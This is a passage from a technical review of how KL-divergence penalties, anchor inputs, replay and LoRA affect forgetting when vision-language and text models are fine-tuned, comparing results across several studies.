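The nearby solution has removed nine tenths of the base model's errors and the model with λ = 2 only a third, although their divergence is almost the same. The penalty preserves the wrong answer, "three", along with the right one, while the labels keep lowering the probability of "herons" unnecessarily. Better labels would help more here than any value of λ. Much of the advantage of on-policy training is that it supplies such labels.

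In some tasks, as with the misread pathology slide, the only correct answer is one the base model almost never gives, so no solution is close to the base model. Choosing different labels can't help there, and a penalty can only keep the model closer to the base model by making it less accurate on the task.

A penalty may also make KL a worse predictor of forgetting. In unpenalised training, divergence on the new task indicates how much the shared weights have changed. But when KL is penalised, the optimiser can find weights that keep the outputs close to the base model's on the penalised inputs while letting them drift on others. The measured KL would then be low even though the model had forgotten earlier abilities.

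Conversely, limiting a quantity can reduce forgetting even if that quantity predicts forgetting poorly. Total weight change was a poor predictor in the toy experiment, yet CPO works by restricting weight changes. Its benefit depends on which weights it protects. Protecting the weights that had moved most gave a final accuracy of 67.3%, compared with 56.2% for protecting the same number of randomly chosen weights and 55.9% for no protection.

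### An experiment that could separate them

A good test would need a task with several correct answers per image, so that accuracy alone doesn't determine the divergence. Researchers could fully fine-tune a VLM's decoder and limit its KL from the base model on the new task in three ways: labels close to the base model's own answers, arbitrary labels with a KL penalty, and arbitrary labels with a lower learning rate. They would then compare models with the same accuracy and KL on the new task. If new-task divergence causes forgetting, all three groups should forget equally. If they forget different amounts, and the differences follow KL on the old tasks' inputs, new-task divergence was only a proxy for divergence on those inputs.

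Another set of runs could try to separate the two divergences by teaching the model very different answers on the new task while keeping its outputs steady on a broad range of other inputs. Where the outputs stay steady, the theorems limit how much the model can forget. It is unclear whether training can do both in a network that uses the same weights for everything.

Reliably detecting a true correlation of 0.5 takes about 30 independent runs, and checkpoints from the same run aren't independent.

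## Does a penalty computed on the fine-tuning data protect other abilities?

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a VLM on X-ray questions and computes the KL penalty on those same questions, which requires no extra data. The penalty keeps the model's answers about X-rays close to the base model's, but it doesn't directly limit changes in the model's answers about charts. It can protect those answers only through the weights that the model uses for both kinds of question.

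### Why protection may not spread

In the earlier case where training changes only the decoder's last matrix, an update on one question changes another question's scores in proportion to the dot product of their hidden vectors. A penalty on the X-ray question limits how far that question's scores move, but it doesn't change the dot product.

Suppose a model can answer only "yes" or "no". The base model gives "yes" a 10% probability on both an X-ray question labeled "yes" and a chart question whose right answer is "no". The X-ray question's hidden vector has length 1, and its dot product with the chart question's hidden vector is 0.5.

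| Training on the X-ray question | "Yes" on the X-ray | "Yes" on the chart |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% |
| Plain SFT, stopped at 99% | 99% | 77% |
| SFT with forward KL, λ = 1 | 55% | 27% |
| Plain SFT, stopped at 55% | 55% | 27% |

The penalty prevents the chart answer from flipping, but stopping early has the same effect. With a real model, the penalty can do better than stopping early because the training answers contain many tokens whose probabilities don't need to change for the new task, such as the ordinary words in an explanation. The penalty can keep those probabilities close to their original values without slowing the model's learning.

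### Financial and scientific reasoning

Chavan and colleagues ran the clearest test of the penalty in full fine-tuning, using the text-only model Qwen3-8B. They trained it separately on FinQA, a set of numerical questions about financial data, and on science questions. The answers in both sets included worked reasoning. The penalty was λ times the reverse KL, computed on the answer tokens. The last column averages scores on five benchmarks, including the school mathematics and coding benchmarks shown.

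| Training of Qwen3-8B (text-only) | New task | School maths | Code | Prior abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | 94.4 | 92.1 | 78.0 |
| FinQA, λ = 0 | 73.4 | 41.8 | 24.4 | 23.6 |
| FinQA, λ = 0.001 | 73.4 | 43.5 | 24.4 | 23.2 |
| FinQA, λ = 0.01 | 71.3 | 42.0 | 17.7 | 21.3 |
| FinQA, λ = 0.1 | 66.0 | 14.2 | 0.0 | 10.6 |
| Science, λ = 0.001 | 81.7 | 93.3 | 60.4 | 62.5 |
| Science, λ = 0.01 | 79.7 | 93.5 | 50.6 | 60.1 |
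| Science, λ = 0.1 | 75.9 | 93.4 | 77.4 | 64.3 |

When the model was fine-tuned on FinQA, a stronger penalty made it worse on every measure in the table. With λ = 0.1, it scored lower on FinQA than the base model, which scored 70.5 in the paper's main experiments.

That run's code score of zero is odd, though, because the base model scores 92.1 on code and the penalty pulls the outputs towards the base model's. The model had probably stopped giving usable answers. The labels and the penalty may have pulled it towards two different styles of reasoning, but this is a guess. The score could also be bad luck, because the table gives one score per setting with no repeat runs.

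The two weaker penalties could hardly have worked. By the reverse-KL formula derived earlier, λ = 0.01 allows a label's probability to rise from one in a million to almost 100%, and λ = 0.1 barely restrains a label that starts at 10%. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about penalties strong enough to keep the outputs close to the original model's.

The science results are harder to interpret because they include no run with λ = 0. Elsewhere in the paper, plain SFT on science left prior abilities at 55.5, but the base model's average there was 81.0, which doesn't match its average in this experiment, so the evaluation must have differed. Code is the fairer comparison because the base model's code scores are close in the two evaluations (91.5 and 92.1). Plain SFT scored 36.6 on code, and the penalised runs scored between 50.6 and 77.4.

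Most of this apparent benefit may have another cause. The run with λ = 0.001 was already 24 points above plain SFT, even though its penalty was too weak to matter. Among the penalised runs, raising λ a hundredfold improved prior abilities by 1.8 points and lowered the science score by 5.8. All of that improvement came from the code test, whose score fell before it rose. A real benefit on science is possible, but these runs can't establish one.

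Chavan and colleagues conclude that KL regularisation does not prevent forgetting. That conclusion is too broad, because they tested only three penalty weights, all with reverse KL on one text-only model. They didn't try forward KL, a larger λ or a VLM. Their usual learning rate is also high. When fine-tuned on FinQA without a penalty, the model lost 54 points of prior ability and gained about three points on the new task. Learning FinQA doesn't require such a loss, since Subspace Tuning without refresh reached 73.0 on it with no drop in prior abilities.

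The appendix also doesn't report how far the penalised models' outputs had moved from the original model's, which would be the most useful measurement. If they had moved a long way even on FinQA, the penalty was too weak, but if they had stayed close on FinQA and moved away on code and mathematics, the anchor inputs were the problem. Given the values of λ, a weak penalty seems at least as likely an explanation as the anchor inputs.

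### Analog circuits

Chen and colleagues report the main positive result for SFT. They trained text-only models on questions and worked answers from 20 electronics textbooks, and report that adding the KL penalty improved accuracy by 2.71 percentage points over SFT alone. Their trained 32-billion-parameter model scored 84.59% on a test of analog circuit knowledge, 15.67 points higher than before training.

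These are scores on the new subject, so they don't show that the penalty protected other abilities. The closest thing to a retention test was a task in which the 32-billion-parameter model designed an operational amplifier within an existing design system. That task requires more than recalling facts, but it is in the same field as the new subject, electronics.

Both studies used reverse KL, but λ = 0.1 worked best in the circuit tests and worst on FinQA. One reason may be the general data in Chen and colleagues' training set. If they computed the penalty on the whole set, as in the standard loss, their anchor inputs covered much more than the new subject.

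The type of base model may matter too. The penalty made little difference to the reasoning model QwQ-32B, and Qwen3-8B also writes long reasoning. Chen and colleagues suggest that reasoning models are unusually sensitive to further fine-tuning. Two models are too few to establish a pattern, but reasoning models may need a different penalty weight from other models.

### Vision-language models under reinforcement learning

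In *Beyond Reasoning Gains*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) apply the X-ray objection to VLMs, arguing that a KL term computed on the current task can't guarantee that a model keeps its broader knowledge. Their alternative, RECAP, replays general data during reinforcement learning and continually adjusts the weight of each training objective.

They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with reinforcement learning on visual reasoning problems. The replay runs also trained on data for locating objects and reading text, using an SFT-style loss for some of it. The table shows five of their nine benchmarks. LISA tests whether a model can mark out the object a question describes, and OCRBench v2 tests reading text in images.

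| Training of Qwen2.5-VL-7B | LISA | MMMU-Pro | MathVerse | MMBench | OCRBench v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 65.1 | 25.6 | 26.3 | 71.8 | 39.5 |
| Reasoning only | 57.6 | 33.9 | 40.7 | 77.8 | 38.6 |
| Replay, equal weights | 65.2 | 31.9 | 36.1 | 75.3 | 38.1 |
| Replay, equal weights, KL penalty | 65.1 | 29.6 | 34.0 | 73.1 | 39.6 |
| RECAP | 67.2 | 34.2 | 40.8 | 78.5 | 39.7 |

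Training on reasoning alone lowered the LISA score by 7.6 points, but Phan and colleagues had switched the penalty off, so the drop is not evidence against it. Their only run with a penalty also used replay, so testing their argument would require a run with the penalty and no replay.

The two equal-weight runs do show what the penalty adds to replay. The penalty moved the score back towards the base model's on eight of the nine benchmarks. On the ninth, LISA, the score already matched the base model's without the penalty. Training without the penalty had improved the score on seven of the eight, and the penalty removed between a fifth and almost two thirds of the improvement. On OCRBench v2, training had lowered the score by 1.4 points, and the penalty removed that loss. As expected, the penalty limited both useful and harmful changes to the model.

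RECAP did better than equal-weight replay on all nine benchmarks, but its weighting rule seems too mild to explain this. For each objective, it adds a measure of recent improvement, c, to a measure of instability, i, and sets the weight in proportion to exp((c + i)/5). After about 100 steps, c is close to 1 for many objectives, while i is about 0.3 for reasoning accuracy and about zero for answer format. Accuracy then gets only 6% more weight than format, since exp(0.06) is 1.06. That difference alone seems too small to add almost five points on MathVerse. The weights probably differed more early in training, and some of the gain may be luck. The stronger finding is that replay of any kind brought LISA back to about the base model's level.

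Phan and colleagues also cite InstructGPT, an instruction-following text model from 2022. Its developers mixed pre-training data into reinforcement learning to reduce drift more than a KL penalty alone could.

Other VLM studies suggest that a penalty computed on the current task's data can still protect some abilities outside that task. The penalty reduced the loss on earlier tasks in *RL Forgets!*, and it helped preserve the POPE score in Lai and colleagues' experiments when the model reasoned before answering. In both studies the model trained on its own answers, and written reasoning contains far more tokens for the penalty to apply to than a one-word label does.

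### Holding the hidden states in place

The best evidence that protecting a model on narrow inputs can also protect its other abilities comes from Anchor-Align, the robot-control method in *Generalizable VLA Finetuning via Representation Anchoring and Language-Action Alignment*. The method adds two losses. An anchoring loss keeps the model's hidden states close to those of a frozen copy of the VLM, and a second loss trains the model to name the direction of the robot's next movement, such as "left" or "up".

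The main experiments used LoRA at rank 64 on a VLM whose language decoder had only half a billion parameters. The researchers tracked its accuracy on GQA, a set of questions about objects and their relations in photographs. After 10,000 steps of ordinary robot training, the model had lost 94% of its original accuracy. With both added losses, it kept about 65% of that accuracy. The anchor inputs were all robot scenes, so the added losses partly protected the model's accuracy even on quite different images.

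This penalty constrains far more than a KL term on a short answer does. Each example contains 512 visual tokens, and each token has a vector of 896 numbers at each of 24 layers, so the penalty pushes about 11 million numbers per example to stay near their original values. A linear layer with 896 inputs is determined by its outputs on 896 linearly independent vectors. Keeping hidden states close to their original values on enough varied tokens therefore comes close to constraining the weights, which would explain why the effect extends to inputs outside the training set.

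The model can still learn because the penalty covers only the image and text positions, not the separate module that produces the movements. A VLM that answers in text has no such module, but a developer could constrain the image and question positions and leave the answer positions unconstrained. It is uncertain whether this would work as well, because the old and new answers would share one vocabulary.

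The GQA result also doesn't show the separate effect of each of the two added losses. Training the model to name directions gives it continued practice with language, which might help it answer questions. The anchoring loss alone kept the hidden states very similar to the original ones, but that is what it trains the model to do.

A robot test with a different VLM gives some further support. Researchers trained the robot to pick up a green mug and then asked it for a pink one. After ordinary training, the robot took the green mug in 90% of trials. With Anchor-Align, it picked up the pink mug every time but managed to put it on a plate in only 40% of trials.

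The paper also compares anchoring alone with milder training. It reports average success rates on LIBERO-PRO, a simulated benchmark that rewords instructions and swaps or moves objects.

| Robot training of a small VLM with LoRA | Success |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training, rank 64 | 61.0% |
| Rank 32 | 60.0% |
| A tenth of the learning rate | 55.8% |
| Weight decay on the LoRA weights | 62.4% |
| Anchoring the hidden states | 68.1% |

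Anchoring clearly got the best robot scores, but the table doesn't include GQA results. The run at a tenth of the learning rate may have needed more steps. Freezing the VLM completely gave only 43.1%, so robot control seems to require some change to the model.

### Skills the base model never had

A penalty for diverging from the base model cannot preserve skills the model gained only in fine-tuning. It can even encourage their loss, since the penalty shrinks as the model returns to its original behaviour.

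*Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* tested this on text-only models, using a reverse KL penalty with weights of 0.001 and 0.01. The paper measures forgetting on the subject the model is training on. For each test question, it takes the model's best success rate at any checkpoint and subtracts its final success rate. If the success rate on a question rises from 20% to 70% and ends at 50%, the model gained 50 points and then lost 20.

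It also records how many questions a model can solve at least once in 64 attempts. Before training, the models could do this for 81% to 86% of the coding questions and 60% to 77% of the mathematics questions. Reinforcement learning made single attempts more accurate but reduced the share of questions solved within 64 attempts. For Qwen3-1.7B on coding, that share fell from 84.8% to 70.3%.

On coding, the stronger KL penalty preserved most of the original coverage but sharply limited the model's gains. On mathematics, where the base models had more to learn, both penalty weights limited the gains and still allowed more forgetting than replay, which trains the model again on its own earlier correct answers. For Qwen3-1.7B on coding, replay kept the share of solvable questions at 83.7% and raised single-attempt accuracy from 63.0% to 65.2%. Replay can preserve correct answers from any point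 in training, while the penalty only compares the model with its starting version.

Reinforcement learning on mathematics collapsed at learning rates of 3 × 10⁻⁶ and above, and adding the KL penalty did not consistently prevent this. Training with replay stayed stable.

Updating the reference model before each new training stage, as Li and Hoiem did, would let the penalty protect skills learned in earlier stages, but the penalty would also preserve any damage those stages had caused.

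### When protection spreads

A penalty computed on the fine-tuning data seems to work best when those data already require some of the abilities the developer wants to keep. Long explanations contain ordinary language and reasoning, and a mixed dataset contains other kinds of question. X-rays with one-word labels offer neither, so a penalty on those answers will probably do little to preserve the model's ability to read charts. Long answers alone aren't enough, since the penalty failed with FinQA even though its answers contained worked reasoning.

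The penalty must also be strong enough to keep the fine-tuned model's outputs close to the base model's. A penalty that strong will block learning unless the correct answers are already fairly likely under the base model.

None of these experiments tests an output penalty on a VLM fully fine-tuned by SFT alone. A developer who tries this should therefore measure the KL divergence on the training questions and on a varied set of other prompts. If the divergence is high on both, the penalty is too weak or the learning rate is too high. If it is low on the training questions but high on the other prompts, raising λ is unlikely to help much, and the penalty needs different anchor inputs.

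## Does the penalty work when it covers other inputs?

A developer who fine-tunes a VLM on X-rays can compute the KL penalty on street photographs, charts and everyday questions instead. These anchor inputs need no labels, because the frozen base model supplies the answers. The loss is then

L(θ) = SFT loss on the new data + λ · average KL(base || tuned) on the anchor inputs

The base model answers each anchor prompt once, before training starts. Each training step then takes a batch of X-ray questions and a batch of anchor prompts, and compares the base and fine-tuned models' next-token probabilities at each position in the stored answers. Storing the base model's probabilities as well would take about 600 gigabytes for 10,000 answers of 200 tokens, with a vocabulary of 151,646 tokens and two bytes per number, so running the frozen base model again is usually easier.

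Computing the KL penalty on inputs from outside the new task avoids its most obvious drawback. In the earlier pathology example, a penalty computed on the slide held the model to a wrong diagnosis of "benign". A penalty computed on charts and photographs doesn't directly constrain the diagnosis, so the developer can use a larger λ.

### How this differs from replay

Replay also adds general inputs to training, but it trains the model to reproduce their labels. If the heron photograph is one of these inputs and its label is "birds", training pushes the model away from "herons", an equally correct answer, even before the model has forgotten anything. Replay therefore teaches the model the annotator's habits as well as preserving its old abilities. The KL penalty, by contrast, has no effect until the model's outputs drift from those of the original model.

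The KL penalty and replay are nearly equivalent when the base model generates the replayed answers. The penalty gives a less noisy gradient because it uses the probability of every token, not just the sampled one. Replay has the advantage when the general data contain better answers than the base model would give.

### Anchors protect what resembles them

The earlier two-answer example shows why the choice of anchors matters. The base model gives "yes" a probability of 10% on every question, and training on the X-ray question raises that probability. The developer now adds a penalty that holds one chart question at 10%. All hidden vectors have length 1, and the vector for each of the other questions has a dot product of 0.5 with the vector for the X-ray question.

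| Question | Dot product with the anchored chart | "Yes" after plain SFT | "Yes" with the anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray | 0.5 | 99% | 99% |
| Anchored chart | 1 | 77% | 10% |
| Similar chart | 0.9 | 77% | 15% |
| Map | 0.5 | 77% | 52% |
| Street photograph | 0 | 77% | 91% |

The model learns the X-ray answer fully and keeps the chart answer, and no penalty on the X-ray question could achieve both here. A similar chart gets almost the same protection. But the answer about the street photograph is worse than with no penalty, because raising the X-ray score without moving the chart score requires larger changes in directions the anchor doesn't cover. The effect may be small in a real network, which can adjust in far more ways, but it is a reason to choose a broad set of anchors over a few narrow ones.

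### Generic images for image encoders

Researchers first tried this on models that match images to text. ZSCL, a 2023 method, fine-tuned CLIP on a series of tasks while training it to match the original CLIP on a reference set of images. The reference images had to be varied, but they needed no labels and didn't have to come from CLIP's original training data.

Ypsilantis, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Infusing fine-grained visual knowledge to Vision-Language Models*, used a similar idea to fine-tune the vision encoders of two newer models, SigLIP and TIPS. The new task was to find photographs of the same item in a narrow domain, such as online products. Between batches of product photographs, they fed the encoder ImageNet pictures and penalised the squared distance between its output vectors and the original encoder's, which they had computed once before training. Like the KL penalty,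 this constrains outputs rather than weights. They needed no text, because the text encoder was frozen and would still match image vectors that hadn't moved.

One study tested SigLIP on food photographs after training it on products. A penalty on weight changes failed to protect food retrieval at any strength that still let the model learn. A strong penalty on the ImageNet vectors kept food retrieval almost at its original level but made the model worse at the product task. The study's final method combines both penalties.

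Ypsilantis and colleagues also report that anchors unrelated to the new domain work better than similar ones, contrary to earlier work that picked anchors for their similarity. This makes sense because a penalty on product-like images restricts the features the encoder has to change. But ImageNet includes pictures of both products and food, so its breadth may matter more than its distance from the new task. These experiments also leave out the language decoder, where most of a VLM's forgetting occurs.

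### A model that writes and draws

Colasurdo and colleagues ran the most informative test on a model that generates text, training Janus-Pro-7B with LoRA. This model can answer questions about images and also generate images, each as a sequence of 576 tokens. It uses the same decoder layers for text and images but a separate output head for each, the part that turns hidden vectors into scores. A KL penalty can therefore cover the text output, the image output or both.

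Most of the runs applied a reverse KL penalty only to the output being trained. The model learned poetry, Welsh, medical abstracts, an anime drawing style and line sketches in separate runs, each starting from the base model. Abilities outside the training target stayed at the base model's level within measurement noise, apart from a few small declines in visual understanding at the strongest settings. This was also true without the penalty (λ = 0), so the penalty doesn't explain it. With the anime style, the penalty's visible benefit was that the model learned the style better.

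Training in sequence gave very different results. Each new run continued to train the same LoRA matrices, with λ = 0.5 on the output being trained. The table gives perplexity (lower is better) on three kinds of text.

| Janus-Pro-7B, LoRA | Welsh | Medical abstracts | General English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 40.7 | 12.8 | 13.7 |
| Chain A: Welsh | 9.56 | 12.1 | 12.2 |
| then anime style | 4,634 | 140 | 229.8 |
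| then medicine | 40.8 | 8.67 | 12.1 |
| Chain B: medicine | 40.8 | 8.67 | 11.9 |
| then anime style | 279,441 | 13,513 | 1,950 |
| then Welsh | 9.64 | 10.9 | 12.4 |

The anime run barely raised general-text perplexity when it started from the base model, from 13.71 to 13.78. But it badly damaged the model's writing when it followed a text run. In chain A, the model produced only whitespace when asked to continue an English sentence, though it still drew pictures in the new style.

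Standard benchmarks did not detect this collapse. The same model scored 87.3% on POPE, compared with 87.0% before the anime run, and its MMLU score fell by only half a point. These tests compared the probabilities of the permitted answers and did not require the model to generate text. In chain B, where the damage was greater, the POPE score fell by about five points and the MMLU score by four.

Reusing the LoRA matrices may be part of the cause. In LoRA's correction BA, B is zero at the start of a fresh run but not after a text run, so any change that image training then makes to A also changes the correction the model uses for text. Full fine-tuning does not use these matrices, so it might not collapse in the same way. Colasurdo and colleagues did not test whether merging each correction into the weights before the next run would help.

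### What the text anchor saved

They repeated the anime run of chain A twice, making one change each time. The first repeat used a fifth of the original learning rate. The second kept the original rate and added a KL penalty on the text output, with λ = 1, computed on general English from Wikipedia. "Style distance" in the table measures how far the model's pictures are from real anime pictures, and was about 0.24 before the run.

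| Anime run after Welsh | Style distance | Welsh perplexity | General English perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original settings | 0.132 | 4,634 | 229.8 |
| A fifth of the learning rate | 0.26 | 669 | – |
| KL anchor on English text | 0.134 | 168.8 | 13.53 |

The lower learning rate did not prevent the collapse. By this measure the model didn't even learn the style, and its perplexity on Welsh was still 16 times the base model's. The anchor kept general English intact without harming the drawing style. The penalty was about 300 times smaller than the image loss, but nothing else was acting on the text output.

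Welsh is a harder test than English, because the English test texts came from the same collection as the anchor texts. The anchored model ended with a Welsh perplexity of 168.8, worse than the 40.7 of the base model, which hadn't had the Welsh run. The English anchors must therefore have protected Welsh only partly. In log terms, they removed a little over half of the damage. Colasurdo and colleagues explain the loss of Welsh by saying that the anchor can restore only what the base model knew. That explains why perplexity didn't return to 9.56, its value after the Welsh run, but not why it ended above 40.7.

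The paper also compares the penalty with replay. In anime runs that started from the base model, the researchers mixed in ordinary training on text. With 7,672 passages, general-text perplexity was 12.5. With only 320 passages from the same subjects, it rose to 55.1, far worse than the 13.8 they got with no text. The model had probably overfitted to the few passages. A KL anchor should be less prone to this, because its penalty is lowest when the model matches the base model exactly. All of these results come from single runs on one model, apart from the two anime runs in the chains, which the researchers repeated with similar results.

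### Which model to use as the reference

A penalty preserves only what its reference model can do, so to preserve Welsh, the reference should be the model as it stood after the Welsh run, and the anchor inputs should include Welsh text. Nobody seems to have tried this. A penalty towards the base model did not preserve Welsh at the end of chain A. After a final run on medical text with that penalty, Welsh perplexity was 40.8, almost exactly what it had been before any training.

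To avoid preserving damage from earlier runs, a developer could use different references for different inputs, such as the original model for charts and the latest one for Welsh. Recording each model's answers before moving on keeps the extra compute fairly low. Another option is a reference that changes slowly. In the self-distillation method of Shenfeld and colleagues, the teacher's weights are by default a running average of the student's. Such an average gradually takes in any damage along with new skills.

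*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested an updated reference model on text-only Qwen3 models. The researchers trained the models with reinforcement learning, first on mathematics and then on chat. During the chat stage, they computed the KL penalty on up to 512 stored mathematics prompts, using the mathematics-trained model as the reference, and applied no penalty to the chat data.

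Their own method, CoKL, penalises only part of the divergence. If the reference model answers correctly with probability s, the forward KL splits into three parts:

KL(reference || tuned) = KL(right or wrong) + s · KL(among right answers) + (1 − s) · KL(among wrong answers)

CoKL penalizes only the divergence among right answers. The nearby solution in the heron example, which almost never outputs "three" but keeps the relative probabilities of "herons" and "birds", has a full KL of 0.14 nats but a CoKL penalty of zero. CoKL thus addresses the complaint that an ordinary penalty preserves mistakes, but it needs a way to check answers automatically.

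The table gives average mathematics accuracy followed by the chat score, which comes from a reward model.

| Text-only, reinforcement learning | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before chat training | 45.9 / −12.9 | 58.6 / −8.9 | 69.8 / −5.1 |
| No penalty | 4.1 / 74.0 | 35.0 / 37.5 | 56.0 / 49.1 |
| Full reverse KL | 34.4 / 61.1 | 41.2 / 38.3 | 23.6 / 37.3 |
| Full forward KL | 35.8 / 67.6 | 52.1 / 36.6 | 62.3 / 50.0 |
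| CoKL | 36.4 / 74.4 | 52.5 / 38.1 | 62.2 / 51.3 |

Forward KL on the old prompts prevented about three quarters of the loss of mathematics ability in the two smaller models and almost half in the largest. The two larger models learned chat about as well as they did without the penalty. CoKL retained hardly any more mathematics ability than full forward KL, and its advantage was mostly in chat. Covering the old task's prompts therefore mattered much more than leaving out the wrong answers. The researchers estimated forward KL from answers sampled from the reference model, so the results also support replaying a model's own answers.

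Reverse KL did worse than forward KL, and in the 4B model it did far worse than no penalty. This isn't a fair test of the KL direction, because the researchers chose the weights on the 1.7B model, settling on 1 for forward KL and 0.001 for reverse. The small weight might explain why reverse KL gave little protection, but not why the 4B model lost another 32 points.

Protection again depended on how closely the test questions resembled the anchor prompts. In the 4B model, forward KL removed 84% of the loss on held-out questions from the same collection as the anchor prompts, 39% on a separate set of competition problems, and 12% on olympiad problems. The order was the same in the 1.7B model but not in the 0.6B model. The olympiad problems are also harder, which may account for some of the gap.

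### A reference that cannot see

The right reference may be the original language model, which still has the language ability that can be damaged when it is turned into a VLM. Irawan, Fuadi and colleagues (2026), in *LINGUDISTILL*, used the original model as the reference while training a small VLM with 460 million parameters on 17 image-and-text datasets.

A text-only model can't normally predict an answer about a picture, so the developers let it use the VLM's keys and values, the stored vectors that attention gathers information from. At each layer, the language model computes its own queries but uses them to attend to the VLM's vectors, which already contain information from the image. This needs no extra parts because the two decoders have the same architecture. After training, they drop the language model.

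They compared applying a forward KL term to all the data with applying it only to the eight datasets that depend mostly on language and reasoning. In the second setup, the other nine datasets, which cover documents and text in images, had only the ordinary SFT loss.

| 460M VLM | Text-only tests | Documents and text in images |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 44.4 | 62.9 |
| SFT | 38.2 | 59.2 |
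| KL on all datasets | 38.8 | 46.1 |
| KL on language datasets only | 44.4 | 55.7 |

Restricting the KL term to certain datasets kept language ability at its starting level, while applying it to all of them badly damaged document reading. The runs also differed in the weight and temperature of the KL term, so the choice of datasets may not explain the whole gap. Even with the restriction, the model read documents worse than after plain SFT. Although a language model is a good reference for reasoning, it is a poor one for copying exact text, such as a serial number on a receipt. The restricted version tended to turn what it saw into plausible language, for example reading the letters "PEAEC" as "peace".

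Every run started from the same VLM, and the final text-only score was exactly the same as that model's. The experiment therefore mainly shows that the KL term prevented further loss, although Irawan and colleagues describe the result as recovering lost ability. They trained each version once.

### Repair after fine-tuning

A developer can also fine-tune first and repair the forgetting afterwards. Chavan and colleagues tested ReInvoke, a KL-based repair, on the text-only Qwen3-8B after full fine-tuning. The last two columns show the change in prior abilities from the base model, in points.

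| Training data | New task, base | New task, SFT | New task, repaired | Prior abilities, SFT | Prior abilities, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 60.2 | 77.6 | 68.4 | −25.5 | −10.7 |
| Pathology | 78.3 | 80.4 | 77.6 | −46.3 | −7.3 |
| Medicine | 74.8 | 72.9 | 71.6 | −44.7 | −5.7 |
| FinQA | 70.5 | 72.3 | 72.2 | −57.3 | −58.5 |

The repair restored most of the ability lost after SFT on pathology and medicine. Code scores rose from almost zero to over 85 in both cases, which suggests that SFT had suppressed the ability to write code rather than erased it. But the repair also undid some of the new learning. The gain over the base model fell from 17.4 points to 8.2 in science, and the small gain in pathology disappeared.

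On FinQA, the repair did not help. Chavan and colleagues do not specify which inputs they used for it, so we cannot tell whether better inputs would have helped. But the repair seems to have barely changed the model. The new-task score hardly moved, and neither did the scores for school mathematics (43.9 before the repair and 43.7 after) or code (15.9 before and 16.5 after). If the choice of inputs had been the only problem, some of these scores would probably have shifted.

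## KL penalty or LoRA at equal gains on the new task

LoRA and the KL penalty both tend to reduce learning as well as forgetting, so comparing one run of each can't show which protects prior abilities better.

### What a fair comparison requires

Suppose a researcher fully fine-tunes a VLM with a KL penalty of λ = 0.1 and trains the same model with LoRA. The penalised model scores 50 on prior abilities and the LoRA model scores 55, so LoRA seems to preserve them better. The table adds runs at other settings, and all its numbers are invented.

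| Training | New task | Prior abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Full, λ = 0.1 | 80 | 50 |
| Full, λ = 0.3 | 75 | 55 |
| Full, λ = 1 | 70 | 58 |
| LoRA, high learning rate | 80 | 46 |
| LoRA, medium learning rate | 75 | 51 |
| LoRA, low learning rate | 70 | 55 |

The researcher compared a model trained with the KL penalty that scored 80 on the new task with a LoRA model that scored 70. When their new-task scores are equal, the penalised model retains three or four points more of its earlier performance than the LoRA model.

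A fair test therefore uses the same base model and data for both methods and varies λ, the LoRA rank and the learning rate. Each method needs its own range of learning rates, since LoRA usually needs a much higher one than full fine-tuning. The researcher then compares retention at new-task scores that both methods reach. If LoRA never scores above 80, the researcher can't compare retention at 85, but the test still shows that LoRA could not learn the new task that well.

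The sweep should include full fine-tuning with λ = 0, to check whether the penalty does anything that a lower learning rate wouldn't. If the penalty uses general anchor inputs, LoRA training should replay the same inputs, because otherwise the test partly compares datasets. The researcher should choose settings on different questions from those used for the final scores.

Testing four penalty weights at four learning rates with three random seeds takes 48 runs, and testing four LoRA ranks the same way takes another 48. Such tests are probably rare because they need so many runs. Sliwa and colleagues come close to this standard for penalties added to LoRA. They vary each method's main setting, average over three seeds and plot old-task accuracy against new-task accuracy. Their weight penalty, LaLoRA, also improved the trade-off on a second mathematics dataset and with a larger Llama model.

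### The closest direct test

*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* compares LoRA with full fine-tuning plus a KL penalty on four text-only models. The models were trained on 5,000 synthetic news articles and then answered 500 multiple-choice questions about them. The penalty weight was fixed at 0.1 and the LoRA rank at 16.

Each cell below gives the news score followed by the average score on instruction following, mathematics and code. The last column shows full fine-tuning without a penalty at a different learning rate. The researchers chose the rate that gave the best news score without lowering the score on any of the three prior skills by more than about five points.

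| Text-only model | Base | Full | Full + KL | LoRA | Full, rate chosen for retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 26.4 / 60.3 | 44.6 / 48.1 | 37.4 / 58.6 | 45.0 / 58.1 | 38.5 / 59.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.5 / 69.7 | 40.9 / 53.3 | 40.1 / 57.5 | 35.6 / 66.0 | 36.3 / 67.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.1 / 58.8 | 35.1 / 48.1 | 33.7 / 47.3 | 31.0 / 55.7 | 33.9 / 57.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 16.3 / 83.1 | 35.4 / 73.9 | 30.8 / 76.0 | 29.9 / 85.1 | 32.6 / 82.0 |

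LoRA looks better than the KL penalty on the two models where the methods nearly matched in either learning or retention. On Qwen3-8B, both methods learned about the same amount, but LoRA retained nine points more. On Qwen2.5-3B, both retained about the same amount, but LoRA learned almost eight points more. On the other two models, the penalised run learned more and forgot more, so it is unclear which method is better.

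But all the methods, including the penalty, used the learning rate at which plain fine-tuning learned the most news, and that rate also causes a lot of forgetting. On Llama, plain fine-tuning at the other rate matched the penalised model's news score and kept ten points more. It also did slightly better than LoRA on both scores for Llama and Qwen2.5-7B, but these gaps are small, and a news score based on 500 questions has a standard error of about two points.

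The shared learning rate probably wasn't right for LoRA either. For Qwen2.5-7B it seems to have been 10⁻⁵, a tenth of the rate Li and colleagues used for LoRA on a VLM. The researchers say they lacked the resources to tune every method, and without that tuning the table can't show whether the penalty or LoRA works better.

The same paper's biomedical test is even less informative. It has only 209 questions, and training with the KL penalty did not improve the 3-billion-parameter model's score, while training with LoRA lowered it by five points.

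### Weight penalties against LoRA

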